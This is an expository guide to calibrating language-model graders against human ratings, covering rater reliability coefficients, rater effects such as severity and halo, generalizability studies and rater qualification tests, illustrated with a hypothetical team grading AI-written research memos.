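# Using Human Ratings to Calibrate Automated Graders: Rater Reliability, Rater Selection and Drift

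## Why human ratings are measurements and not ground truth

An automated grader is a program, now usually a large language model, that reads a piece of work and scores it. Testing companies use automated graders to score essays, and AI developers use them to score the summaries, answers and reports their own systems write. Their appeal is mostly that they cost less than human graders. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes expert human graders as the gold standard for judging quality, but also as expensive and slow.

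Open-ended work rarely has an answer key, so checking whether a grader's scores mean anything usually requires human ratings. According to *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a guide from the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS), scoring programs almost always learn to predict human ratings. The case for a program's scores can therefore often be no stronger than the case for the human ratings.

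Calibrating a grader means adjusting its scores to a human standard and then estimating how much error remains. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, shows why adjustment alone is not enough. Twelve language models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national high-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all about the same, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. Calibration on a sample of human-scored essays removed that kind of offset but not each model's disagreements with people over particular essays, and a correlation near 0.5 allows for many of these. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar pattern for software that talks with callers, where people and graders often agree on the order of scores but differ on the scale. It adds the condition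 that the human baseline must already be stable.

Each rating in that baseline is a number someone chose after reading a text and consulting scoring rules. A colleague, or the same person at another time, might have chosen a different number.

A hypothetical team grades research memos written by an AI system, scoring the soundness of each memo's argument from 0 to 10. The team wants a language model to do the grading eventually, so it first hires people to score a few hundred memos. It selects these people with a screening test it wrote.

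### From the construct to the reported result

Soundness, the quality the team cares about, is the construct, and nobody can observe it directly in a memo. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a framework from the social sciences for such cases. The framework starts with the varied meanings people attach to a concept, narrows them to an explicit definition, turns the definition into instruments (guidelines, annotators, scoring rules), and uses those instruments to produce measurements. Wallach, Desai and colleagues point out that abstract concepts have no directly observable and universally accepted labels against which to check the measurements. An automated grader adds a few more steps to this process.

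| Link | In the memo team | Error that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Soundness of a memo's argument | The team's idea of soundness omits something, such as attention to rival explanations |
| Rubric | A page of rules for scores from 0 to 10 | Vague wording, or rules that reward whatever is easy to count |
| Raters | The people who passed the screening test | The pool lacks knowledge, or shares one point of view |
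| Ratings | Single scores from 0 to 10 | Misreading, fatigue, strictness, the influence of the previous memo |
| Reference score | The average rating of each memo | Too few ratings, or an average that hides a split |
| Automated grader | A language model with the rubric in its instructions | A steady offset from the raters, or reliance on features such as length |
| Reported result | "The system's memos average 7.1" | New memos that differ from the calibration memos, drift in the scoring over time, no margin of error |

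An error near the top of the table affects everything below it. Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring how much text demeans social groups. A researcher might define this by a list of linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, and a colleague might then notice that the list leaves out common slurs. Careful annotators won't fix the omission, because they count only the patterns on the list.

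Rubric wording can affect how often raters agree. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a rubric in which a score of 3 originally required a thorough and accurate explanation with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The revised rule called for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this type raised agreement between raters by up to 30%, reportedly without reducing validity. However, the revised rule no longer mentions thoroughness, so a team making the same change should be sure that it doesn't need to measure it.

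Ratings also depend on how they are collected. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, apply survey research on questionnaires to labelling data for AI. In one experiment they describe, researchers randomly assigned people to different layouts for marking tweets as hateful or offensive. People applied both labels more often when the two questions were on separate screens than when they were on one. Another study found that people were less likely to flag tweets that came later in the sequence. The cause could be boredom or contrast with worse tweets seen earlier, but the design did not allow the researchers to determine which.

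The grader adds a different kind of error. ETS argues that if a team assigns work to raters at random, the difference between two raters' scores reflects their individual quirks and is related to features of the work only by chance. The difference between a program's score and a person's score also reflects the person's quirks, but it may include a systematic error as well. The memo team's grader might mark down every memo that argues from case studies, even though its scores are, on average, no further from the raters' scores than two raters' scores are from each other.

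### The true-score model

Test theory puts the basic idea in one line:

observed rating = true score + error

The true score is the average that a memo would get over endless ratings by the same kind of rater under the same rubric. Error is whatever separates a single rating from that average: a skimmed paragraph, a bad mood, the strictness of the person who happened to draw the memo. Over endless ratings the errors cancel, and since they have no correlation with the true scores, the variances add:

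Var(observed) = Var(true) + Var(error)

Reliability is the share of observed variance that comes from real differences between items, Var(true) / Var(observed). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, splits the variance further into parts for items, raters and the interactions between them.

Suppose the memos' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the error in a single rating has a standard deviation of 1.5. The variances are 4 and 2.25, so the reliability of one rating is 4 / 6.25, or 0.64. If the same raters then score a batch of more similar memos, whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, reliability falls to 1 / 3.25, or about 0.31, even though the rating error hasn't changed. A reliability figure therefore describes the raters and the items together. Coefficients for automated graders can be misread in the same way.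 *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) discusses a coefficient of 0.52 that could be mistaken for a property of the grader, although a scorer that made no errors would have got the same 0.52 on the same responses.

"True score" is an unfortunate name, because a true score can be wrong. Say that a memo's argument deserves a 4. It reads beautifully, though, and every rater whom the team would ever hire adds about 3 points for that. Its true score is 7. In symbols,

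true score = score on the construct + error that all the raters share

If some raters give a 6 and others an 8 to a memo that deserves a 4, averaging twenty ratings will bring the team closer to 7, not to 4. ETS makes the same point in a footnote: an error that all raters commit produces no difference between any two raters' scores. Comparing raters will therefore not reveal it. A screening test that passes people for sharing the team's taste can produce a group of raters who share such an error.

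The opposite objection is that the model counts too much disagreement as error. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tutor's hint that one experienced teacher would code as good support and another as giving the answer away, both based on defensible views of teaching. Similarly, if half the raters give a memo 9 and half give it 3, for reasons that each could defend, the model's true score is 6, even though no rater thinks the memo deserves a 6. The team would then be calibrating its grader to a compromise it never chose. It would do better to look at the split first and decide what it means by soundness.

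### Reliability, agreement and validity

Agreement is how often, or how closely, two sets of ratings match. If two raters put a set of memos in the same order but one always scores 2 points lower, they never give the same score, yet either rater's scores would work for ranking. Raters can also agree often without being useful for ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, examined ratings of news summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Pairs of raters gave identical scores for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but most raters seldom used the low end of the scale and tended to give 7s. The summaries may have been that accurate, but raters who could not tell a good summary from a fair one would have matched about as often.

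Validity is the degree to which scores reflect the construct they are meant to measure. Ratings can be reliable without being valid. Thomas and colleagues give the example of observers who take "student engagement" to mean "raising hands". These observers can agree almost perfectly, but a program trained on their labels will miss students who are engaged but don't raise their hands.

In the SummEval data set, three experts and five crowdworkers separately rated 1,600 machine-written news summaries, using the same instructions. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) estimated the reliability of the panels' average coherence ratings at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, both respectable. The correlation between the two averages was only 0.04, and for the other three qualities it ranged from 0.006 to 0.072. Noise cannot explain such low correlations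 between two reliable panels. In terms of the true-score model, each summary had two true scores, one for each kind of rater, and the two were almost unrelated. A language model that graded the same summaries correlated with the experts at 0.55 on average and with the crowd at 0.04, so a developer could have judged it decent or useless depending on which panel's ratings he used.

Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right, and it is unknown why the experts and the crowd disagreed. They were different people, but they also followed different procedures, since the experts did a second round in which they could see each other's first scores. The expert ratings were more useful for comparing the 16 summarising systems, though. Which system had written a summary explained 18 to 34% of the variation in the expert ratings. It explained about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, no more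 than chance would produce, so the crowd ratings were no help in comparing systems, however consistent they were.

Checking the validity of ratings generally takes evidence from outside the rating panel. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) compares grades on open answers by trainee tutors with the trainees' scores on multiple-choice questions about the same skill. Human grades correlated with the multiple-choice scores at 0.42, and grades from two language models at 0.41 and 0.48. With fewer than a hundred participants, these correlations are too close to rank, but they make it hard to treat the human grades as the truth and the models' departures from them simply as mistakes.

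Automated graders' verdicts are also measurements and not ground truth. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven graders, which scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts when an edit did not change the relevant quality, but only 0.319 for changing their verdicts when it did.

### Severity, halo and centrality

Some rating error follows patterns, which researchers call rater effects. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) catalogues the effects researchers had studied over the previous 75 years. Three of them come up constantly.

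Severity is a steady tendency to score lower than other raters do, and its opposite is leniency. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) reports that specialists generally consider severity the most pervasive and damaging rater effect. If one of the memo team's raters scores 2 points low and happens to rate most of the economics memos, the AI system will look bad at economics. One severe rater among many adds to the error term, but a pool that is severe as a whole shifts the true scores, and only a comparison with an outside benchmark would reveal that shift.

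Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression influences every sub-score. If the team also asks for separate marks for evidence, logic and clarity, a rater who enjoyed the prose might give a memo with thin evidence an 8 on all three, and the marks would then seem to confirm one another. Halo is hard to prove because good work is often good in several ways at once. In SummEval, scores for different qualities had an average correlation of 0.54 among crowdworkers and 0.44 among experts. This suggests some halo in the crowdworkers' scores, though Narayanan found it far too small to explain the disagreement between the panels.

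Raters show centrality when they avoid the ends of the scale. For example, they give a 6 to a memo that deserves a 9 and a 4 to one that deserves a 2. The average may be correct, but the differences between memos shrink, and a grader calibrated on these ratings will also bunch its scores toward the middle.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found severity and centrality effects among the 15 trained raters who scored the news summaries. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly harsh. One of the harsh raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. Some of the estimates rest on few ratings, but the ranking of the summarising systems changed once the analysis accounted for which raters had scored which summaries.

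### Where the methods come from

Most of these methods come from essay and speaking tests, where a candidate's university place or visa may depend on which examiner scores the response. Eckes traces the concern to F. Y. Edgeworth, who wrote in 1890 of the "element of chance". Large testing organisations responded by standardising the rating process. They write the rubric, collect sample answers with notes, train raters on them, test the raters before letting them score, and keep checking them afterwards, often by mixing in answers that experts have already scored. Knowing the subject does not exempt raters from these steps, because "content knowledge alone is not sufficient" (ETS, 2010).

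AI developers have adopted the testing industry's statistical methods more readily than its staffing practices. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish contrast testing companies' large pools of career raters, where one or two unusual raters barely affect the scores, with the crowdworkers and temporary experts who label data for AI. Those pools may be smaller and less well trained, so a few unusual raters have more influence. If the memo team hires six people who share the work equally and one of them scores like Rater 10, a sixth of the ratings it uses as its standard will come from someone who scores harshly and rarely uses either end of the scale.

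## Measuring how reliable the ratings are

The memo team can find a rater like that, and estimate how much error its ratings contain, by having several people score the same memos in a pilot before calibration.

### The pilot

Ideally the team would compare its raters' scores with correct ones. Krippendorff notes in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti* that correct scores are rarely available, so researchers test whether other people would produce the same ratings. For this test, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) write in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, all the raters must follow the same instructions and work independently. They add that the items should be roughly a random sample of the work the team wants to score, and that the team should be able to find comparable raters elsewhere.

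Independence means raters don't discuss the memos or see each other's scores during the pilot. They also shouldn't see the automated grader's score or learn which system wrote a memo. The SummEval experts didn't work independently in their second round, so their final scores may match more closely than those of experts working alone.

The condition about finding similar raters elsewhere may not hold when the original raters have inside knowledge. *Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice* (Webb, McColley and colleagues, 2026) describes a student's account of treating "Leah", who had eaten bad shrimp. The researchers knew that Leah was an orange, a prop in a class exercise, but a language model given only the text would have no way to detect this. Raters with such knowledge may agree more closely than outsiders could, so if the memo team's own staff rate the pilot, their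 agreement may overstate what hired raters will achieve.

*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) gives a rule of thumb of at least 30 varied items and three raters. The memo team, which has six raters, could draw 60 memos at random and give each to three people, using every possible trio equally often. Each rater would then score 30 memos, and every pair of raters would have 12 in common. If the six instead formed two fixed trios with 30 memos each, and one trio gave lower scores, the team couldn't tell whether that trio was stricter or had received worse memos.

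Each rater should also score about ten memos a second time to show how consistent they are. Waiting about a week, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, and changing the order of the memos make it harder to remember the first scores. If raters differ from their own earlier scores almost as much as they differ from each other, most of the panel's disagreement comes from inconsistency rather than differences of opinion.

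The team needs this overlap even if it later pays for only one rating per memo, because a single low score could mean either a bad memo or a strict rater. For this reason, *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark) recommends a pilot with multiple ratings whenever the main work will use single ones.

### Five coefficients

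| Coefficient | Formula | Use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Matching items / all items | A quick first check | High by chance when one score dominates |
| Cohen's kappa | (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) | Two raters, unordered categories | Depends on how common each category is |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E) | Two raters, ordered scores | Can be high when raters never match exactly |
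| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − Do / De | Any number of raters, any type of scale, missing ratings | Also falls when scores are skewed |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Var(items) / [Var(items) + Var(error)] | Numerical scores from one rater or a panel | Several versions, which can give very different answers |

Po is the share of items on which two raters match. Pe is the share on which they would match by chance if each kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. In weighted kappa, O and E are the observed and chance proportions for each pair of scores, and the weight w is the squared difference between the two scores. Do and De are the average disagreement observed and expected by chance.

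Suppose two raters mark 100 memos as pass or fail and agree on 88 of them. Both pass 85 memos and both fail 3. They split on the other 12, and each is the stricter rater on 6. Each rater therefore passes 91 memos and fails 9, so chance agreement is 0.91² + 0.09², or about 0.836, and

kappa = (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.27

In a more mixed batch, the raters again agree on 88 memos, passing 44 and failing 44. Each rater passes half the memos overall, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.38 / 0.5 = 0.76.

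The kappa of 0.27 reflects real disagreement about which memos are bad. Of the 9 memos that one rater failed in the first batch, the other failed only 3, compared with 44 of 50 in the mixed batch. The 88% agreement in the first batch is therefore misleading if the team wants to catch bad memos. The low kappa doesn't prove that the raters are careless, because a batch with so few bad memos gives them little chance to show that they can recognise one. Reporting the four counts beside kappa lets readers see whether a low value comes from frequent disagreement or from a shortage of bad memos.

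The same thing happens in medicine. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* compares two sets of judgments by a pair of rheumatologists who agreed on 38 of 46 patients both times. Kappa was 0.63 when they saw the disease progressing in 37% of patients, and lower when they saw it in 80%. Because of this effect, University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* recommends balancing positive and negative cases in a reliability study, which conflicts with the advice to sample at random. The memo team could keep its random sample and add a batch of memos it suspects are bad, as long as it reports the two results separately, because the coefficient from the balanced batch would not describe routine scoring.

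Hayes and Krippendorff also criticize kappa because a steady difference in strictness between raters can raise it. If one rater in the batch with 85 joint passes is the stricter one on all 12 split memos, agreement is still 88%, but kappa rises from 0.27 to 0.30. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.27 in both cases because it estimates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled scores.

On a scale from 0 to 10, plain kappa also counts a 6 against a 7 as a complete disagreement. Quadratic weighted kappa gives that one-point difference a weight of 1 and a five-point difference a weight of 25. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, this makes it close to an intraclass correlation. If two raters' scores each have a standard deviation of 2 points, and one rater always scores a point lower than the other, their average squared difference is 1. If their scores were paired at random, it would be the two variances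 plus the squared one-point gap, or 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/9, or 0.89, although the raters never give the same score. With more similar memos, whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, the same one-point gap lowers weighted kappa to 0.67.

Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated with missing ratings, so it suits a pilot like the memo team's, in which each rater scores only half the memos. The result depends on how the team chooses to measure the distance between two scores. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed an election challenger, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. They supplied 159 of the 200 possible ratings. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation took the order of the steps into account and 0.48 when it treated them as unrelated labels, because most disagreements were one step apart.

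An estimate of alpha from 40 articles is also uncertain. Hayes and Krippendorff resampled the pairs of ratings 10,000 times and got a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. There was about a 1% chance that the true alpha was below 0.70 and about a 95% chance that it was below 0.80, so the ratings would be fairly safe for a project that could accept 0.70 but not for one that needed 0.80. They dismiss the more common test of whether agreement is better than chance, because ratings can easily pass it and still be too unreliable to use.

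Webb and colleagues recommend calculating several coefficients, since a category that is rare in one group of students may be common in another. This is sensible if the team reports all of them, but reporting only the highest could make its raters look more reliable than they are.

### Consistency, absolute agreement and the panel's mean

An intraclass correlation is the reliability ratio from the true-score model, with the error divided into parts. Ten Hove and colleagues distinguish two main versions. For a single rater,

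consistency = Var(items) / [Var(items) + Var(rest)]

absolute agreement = Var(items) / [Var(items) + Var(raters) + Var(rest)]

Var(raters) is the variance in severity between raters. Var(rest) covers the raters' different opinions of particular items, plus noise. Averaging the ratings of k raters divides each of these error terms by k.

AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlation* reproduces a classic set of scores from 1979, in which four raters scored the same six subjects. The raters ordered the subjects similarly, but one gave an average score of 7.67 and another an average of 2.5. The variance comes to 2.56 for subjects, 5.24 for raters and 1.02 for the rest, which gives these coefficients:

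| | One rater | Mean of four raters |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Absolute agreement | 0.29 | 0.62 |

A paper could truthfully report any of the four numbers as "the ICC". Cronbach's alpha, which many researchers report as a measure of reliability, equals the highest of them, 0.91.

The right version depends on how the team will use the scores. If it wants to report that a system's memos average 7.1, or to reject memos below 5, it needs absolute agreement because rater severity affects the scores. Consistency is enough for ranking memos if the same people score all of them. When different people score different memos, a memo can rank low because a strict rater scored it. Ten Hove and colleagues therefore add part of the rater variance back into the consistency formula, and they add more when the raters overlap less. A statistical correction for severity can remove some of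 this error.

The team also has to calculate reliability for the number of raters who will later score each memo. If only one person will score each memo, a reliability of 0.91 for a panel's mean doesn't show that those scores will be reliable.

Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. They apply these labels to the confidence interval, not just the estimate. In their example, an ICC of 0.932 from 30 subjects and three raters has an interval from 0.879 to 0.965, so they call the reliability good to excellent. The cutoffs are the same however much the subjects vary.

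### How many raters a score needs

If one rater's reliability is r, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the mean of k raters:

reliability of the mean = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

A single-rater reliability of 0.5 rises to 0.75 with three raters, 0.83 with five and 0.9 with nine. The first two extra raters add 0.25, while the last four add only 0.07. The memo team's single-rater reliability of 0.64 would rise to 0.84 with three raters and 0.90 with five. These gains also matter for calibration, because rating error limits how closely even a perfect grader could match the scores.

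The prediction holds only if the new raters are as good as the old ones and make independent errors. If the team hires quickly and gets less careful people, or lets its raters confer, it will gain less than the formula predicts.

The formula also works in reverse, which helps in interpreting a study by Li and colleagues on whether the choice of grading scale affects human and automated scores. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six AI benchmarks. The tasks ranged from comparing the meaning of two sentences to judging summaries and moral choices. Every student scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in random order and in separate sessions. They could use fractions on all three scales, so the study compared numerical ranges, not the number of available scores.

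| Scale | Human ICC, panel of 12 | Implied ICC, one rater | Agreement between human and model means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.840 |

The nearly perfect human ICCs are for the mean of twelve people's ratings. Converted to a single rater, they are only moderate by Koo and Li's labels. The conversion also makes the differences between tasks easier to see. On the 0–5 scale, the panel's reliability was 0.978 for sentence similarity and 0.881 for the truthfulness of answers, while a single rater's would be about 0.79 and 0.38, respectively.

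Reliability calculated across several tasks can hide low reliability on one of them. The six models had a reliability of 0.944 across all the items on the 0–5 scale but only 0.573 on summaries, where the human panel had 0.930. The tasks with clearer answers dominated the pooled figure, an effect Li and colleagues call a "reliability illusion". A team that scores several kinds of work should calculate reliability separately for each.

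Li and colleagues favour the 0–5 scale, which gave the best overall agreement between people and models. The evidence against the 0–10 scale is weaker than it appears in the table. Reliability among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, but among the six women it barely changed, from 0.933 to 0.932. A few raters who used the 0–10 scale differently could explain the drop. This study isn't enough reason for the memo team to abandon its 0–10 scale, but the team could try both scales in its pilot.

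### More raters or more items

Unlike Spearman-Brown, which treats all rating error alike, generalizability theory divides error by source, so a team can see where more spending would reduce it most. A generalizability study first estimates the variance from each source. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict the error of designs the team hasn't tried.

Suppose the memo team's pilot produces these estimates for a single rating:

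| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 4.00 | Memos differ in their true scores |
| Raters | 0.50 | Some raters are stricter on every memo |
| Items × raters | 1.00 | Raters have different opinions of particular memos |
| Occasions and other noise | 0.75 | The same rater scores the same memo differently on another day |

The total is 6.25, and the items' share of it is again 0.64. Without the repeated ratings, the team would know only the sum of the last two rows, 1.75.

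If the team needs an accurate score for each memo, rating more memos won't help. It can have the same rater read each memo again or add a second rater. A second reading halves only the 0.75 error term, leaving an error variance of 0.50 + 1.00 + 0.375, or about 1.9. A second rater halves all three error terms, leaving about 1.1. Both options require one extra rating per memo, so adding a second rater is the better choice.

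The answer changes if the team wants a system's average score. Now the choice of memos is a source of error as well, because another set might have been better or worse. If the raters share the work equally, the variance of the average is

4.00 / memos + 0.50 / raters + 1.75 / ratings

With a budget of 300 ratings, the team could choose among several plans:

| Plan | Different memos | Standard error of the average |
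|---|---|---|
| One rater scores every memo | 300 | 0.72 |
| Three raters all score the same memos | 100 | 0.46 |
| Six raters all score the same memos | 50 | 0.41 |
| Six raters each score their own 50 memos | 300 | 0.32 |

With one rater, the estimate is poor however many memos she reads, because her severity affects all of them. The last plan works best because it uses many memos and all six raters. But it provides only one rating per memo, so the team can't use it to estimate reliability and would get noisy reference scores for calibration. It makes sense only after the pilot. The estimates are also rough, particularly the variance in severity, which comes from just six people.

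Comparing systems is different again, since a strict rater who scores all of them lowers every average equally. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the error variance for this case as

Var(systems × items) / items + Var(systems × raters) / raters + Var(rest) / (items × raters)

The middle term is large when raters favour different systems. Adding more items will not reduce it, so the team would need more raters.

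The number of ratings needed depends on the task, as two published studies show. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied generalizability theory to essay scores. With two writing tasks and two raters, reliability was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters, and adding tasks raised both. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), researchers paid crowdworkers to check explanations of what individual neurons in an AI model respond to. With about $0.70 to spend on each explanation and a price of $0.004 per rating, they chose two raters and 90 inputs per neuron. They chose two raters because one of their two methods of combining ratings worked best with two, and the other worked almost equally well with one or two.

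Using few raters per item saves money but may make the results unreliable when the same people score many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared analyses that ignored each rater's behaviour across items with analyses that accounted for it. For one measure of error, accounting for it raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on a dataset called DICES, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in practice, to find the main sources of error before spending the full budget. For human raters, the pilot could vary the time of day or the order of the memos.

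### What no coefficient detects

These coefficients can't detect an error that all the raters share, because they count it as part of the true score. Such an error can even raise reliability. Suppose that only 3.00 of the 4.00 points of variance between memos come from soundness, and the other 1.00 comes from fluent prose, which all six raters reward. The pilot's reliability is still 0.64, although soundness accounts for only 3.00 / 6.25, or 48%, of the total variance. If the team replaced its raters with otherwise identical people who ignored style, the ratings would measure soundness better, but reliability would fall to 3.00 / 5.25, or 0.57.

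A larger panel would not solve the problem either. With nine of the original raters, the reliability of the mean would be 0.94, but soundness would account for only 71% of the variance. As more raters of the same kind were added, reliability would approach 1, but the share due to soundness would level off at 75%.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes the same distinction for automated graders. A generalizability study shows whether scores would hold up under other acceptable conditions, but showing that they measure the construct takes further evidence. This evidence usually includes a comparison with trained human raters, which won't reveal errors the raters share with the grader.

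To find an error that its raters share, the team has to vary something other than which of them scores a memo. For a grader that picks the better of two answers, Stanford AIMS Lab suggests swapping their order, since a grader that favours whichever answer comes first will then pick the other one. The memo team could have an editor rewrite some memos in plainer prose without changing the arguments, then randomly assign the two versions to different raters. If the plain versions score lower on average, the raters are rewarding style. This only works for errors that someone on the team has thought of. To find others, the team needs raters who don't share its assumptions.

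## Choosing raters with a qualification test

The memo team wrote its screening test to keep out people who can't apply its rubric. Testing companies have used similar tests for decades as one step in a longer process.

### The testing industry's routine

A company first sets minimum credentials. ETS recommends requirements such as a level of education or knowledge of the subject. It also recommends efforts to recruit from underrepresented groups, because a varied pool can bring in perspectives that reduce bias. Raters who meet the requirements may still lack knowledge they need. In one ETS case study, raters of social-studies answers needed a college degree but not in a particular field, so the training materials supplied background knowledge for each question. Even specialists could have benefited from these materials, since someone who knows American history may know little economics.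 The memo team's raters will have similar gaps in knowledge if its AI system writes about many subjects.

Next, raters study the rubric and sample responses that experts have already scored, then practise scoring more of these responses with feedback. Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston (2005), in *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments*, observe that people often have their own ideas of a good response and must set them aside where the rubric differs.

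Candidates then take a qualification test, which the industry usually calls a certification test. Each candidate scores a set of responses alone, and the company compares the scores with an answer key. In an example from Baldwin and his co-authors for a six-point scale, at least 25 of 50 scores must match the key exactly, and no more than two may differ from it by more than one point. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) describes a shorter test from an American school assessment scored from 0 to 2. Raters had to match the key on seven of ten responses in at least one of two sets, and a single two-point error meant failing that set.

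McClellan (2010), in *Constructed-Response Scoring*, describes a further test that qualified raters must pass at the start of every shift. Raters who fail it get more training and a second try, and those who fail again can't score that day. According to ETS's *Online Scoring*, a page for prospective raters, most of the company's programs require such tests daily.

During the shift, the company also mixes pre-scored responses into the live work without telling raters which ones they are, to see how people score when they don't know that anyone is checking. ETS describes one program that hid a pre-scored response in about every 20th place and another, with less regular scoring, that used every 10th. At one in 20, a memo rater who scores 300 memos would see only 15 pre-scored ones. If her accuracy is 75%, an estimate from 15 memos has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the team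 would have to combine results over a long period before judging her.

Hidden responses can also make raters look more accurate than they are. McClellan explains that experts choose these responses as clear examples of each score, so the set leaves out the borderline cases that raters find hardest.

### How much a short test can tell

A qualification test measures the rater with some error. Attali (2019) argues in *Rater Certification Tests* that these tests, as companies use them, are likely to have fairly low reliability, and reports data that support this. One reason is that the tests are short. Palermo notes that many have no more than two sets of ten responses. Training may also lower reliability by making candidates more alike.

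Suppose the memo team's test has 20 memos and a pass mark of 14. A score counts as correct if it falls within one point of the key. A candidate's true accuracy, p, is the share of memos she would get right over endless tests of this kind. If the memos are equally hard and her errors are independent, the chance of getting exactly x right is

C(20, x) × pˣ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ˣ

where C(20, x) is the number of ways to choose x memos from 20. Adding up the chances for 14 through 20 gives the probability that she passes. Someone whose true accuracy is 65% passes about 42% of the time, while someone at 75% fails about 21% of the time. A candidate at exactly 70% would get the same result on two equivalent tests only 52% of the time, hardly more often than two coin tosses match.

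Raising the pass mark only trades one mistake for the other. With a mark of 16, the 65% candidate passes just 12% of the time, but the 75% candidate fails 59% of the time. A longer test reduces both mistakes:

| Memos | Pass mark | Candidate at 65% passes | Candidate at 75% fails | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 51% | 22% | 0.33 |
| 20 | 14 | 42% | 21% | 0.50 |
| 50 | 35 | 28% | 16% | 0.71 |
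| 100 | 70 | 17% | 10% | 0.83 |
| 200 | 140 | 8% | 5% | 0.91 |

The reliability column assumes that the candidates' true accuracies average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the 20-memo test would have a reliability of about 0.19.

If each memo takes 15 minutes to score, a 100-memo test takes a candidate 25 hours. A faster approach is to give everyone 20 memos, then give another 30 to those who get between 12 and 16 right, since the first result is least conclusive for them.

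Second attempts make a test more lenient. If the team lets people who fail try again with 20 new memos, the 65% candidate's chance of passing at least once rises to 66%, and the 75% candidate's chance of failing both times falls to 5%. Under the rule in Palermo's program, someone who matched the key half the time would have about a 31% chance of passing, ignoring the ban on two-point misses. A lenient test matters less for a company that keeps checking raters than for a team that tests them once.

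If 14 of the 20 memos have key scores of 5, 6 or 7, a candidate can pass by giving every memo a 6. ETS therefore recommends covering the whole range of scores where appropriate, and Baldwin and colleagues warn against rewarding raters who avoid the ends of the scale. The team also needs test forms of similar difficulty, or 14 correct answers on one form will mean something different from 14 on another.

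The pass mark needs a justification. *Rater Performance Standards for Classroom Observation Instruments* criticises observation programs for measuring raters against a standard without first defining how accurate and consistent they need to be. One way to choose a mark is to see what good raters can achieve. Powers, Kubota and colleagues (1998), in *Qualifying Essay Readers for an Online Scoring Network (OSN)*, had experienced and inexperienced readers score essays before and after standard training. They concluded that a program could defend a pass mark of about 90%, counting a score as accurate if it was within one point of the established score. That number depends on the scale and the essays, so the memo team could choose its own mark by having a few people it already trusts take its test, provided they didn't help write the key.

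### Whether passing predicts later accuracy

Ricker-Pedley (*An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, 2011) had 45 raters score 75 essays as a test and then 100 more as if scoring live. All the essays answered a retired question from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, and had scores vetted in advance. Raters who did better on the test were also more accurate afterwards. Longer tests were more reliable and predicted exact agreement better, but accuracy on even a ten-essay test had what Ricker-Pedley calls a reasonable correlation with later accuracy.

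The ten-essay test classified 87% of raters correctly, using the 75-essay test as the standard. This figure doesn't measure how well the ten-essay test predicts the quality of raters' later work. It's also hard to interpret without knowing how many raters passed. If 85% passed each test, two unrelated tests would still give the same result for about 75% of raters.

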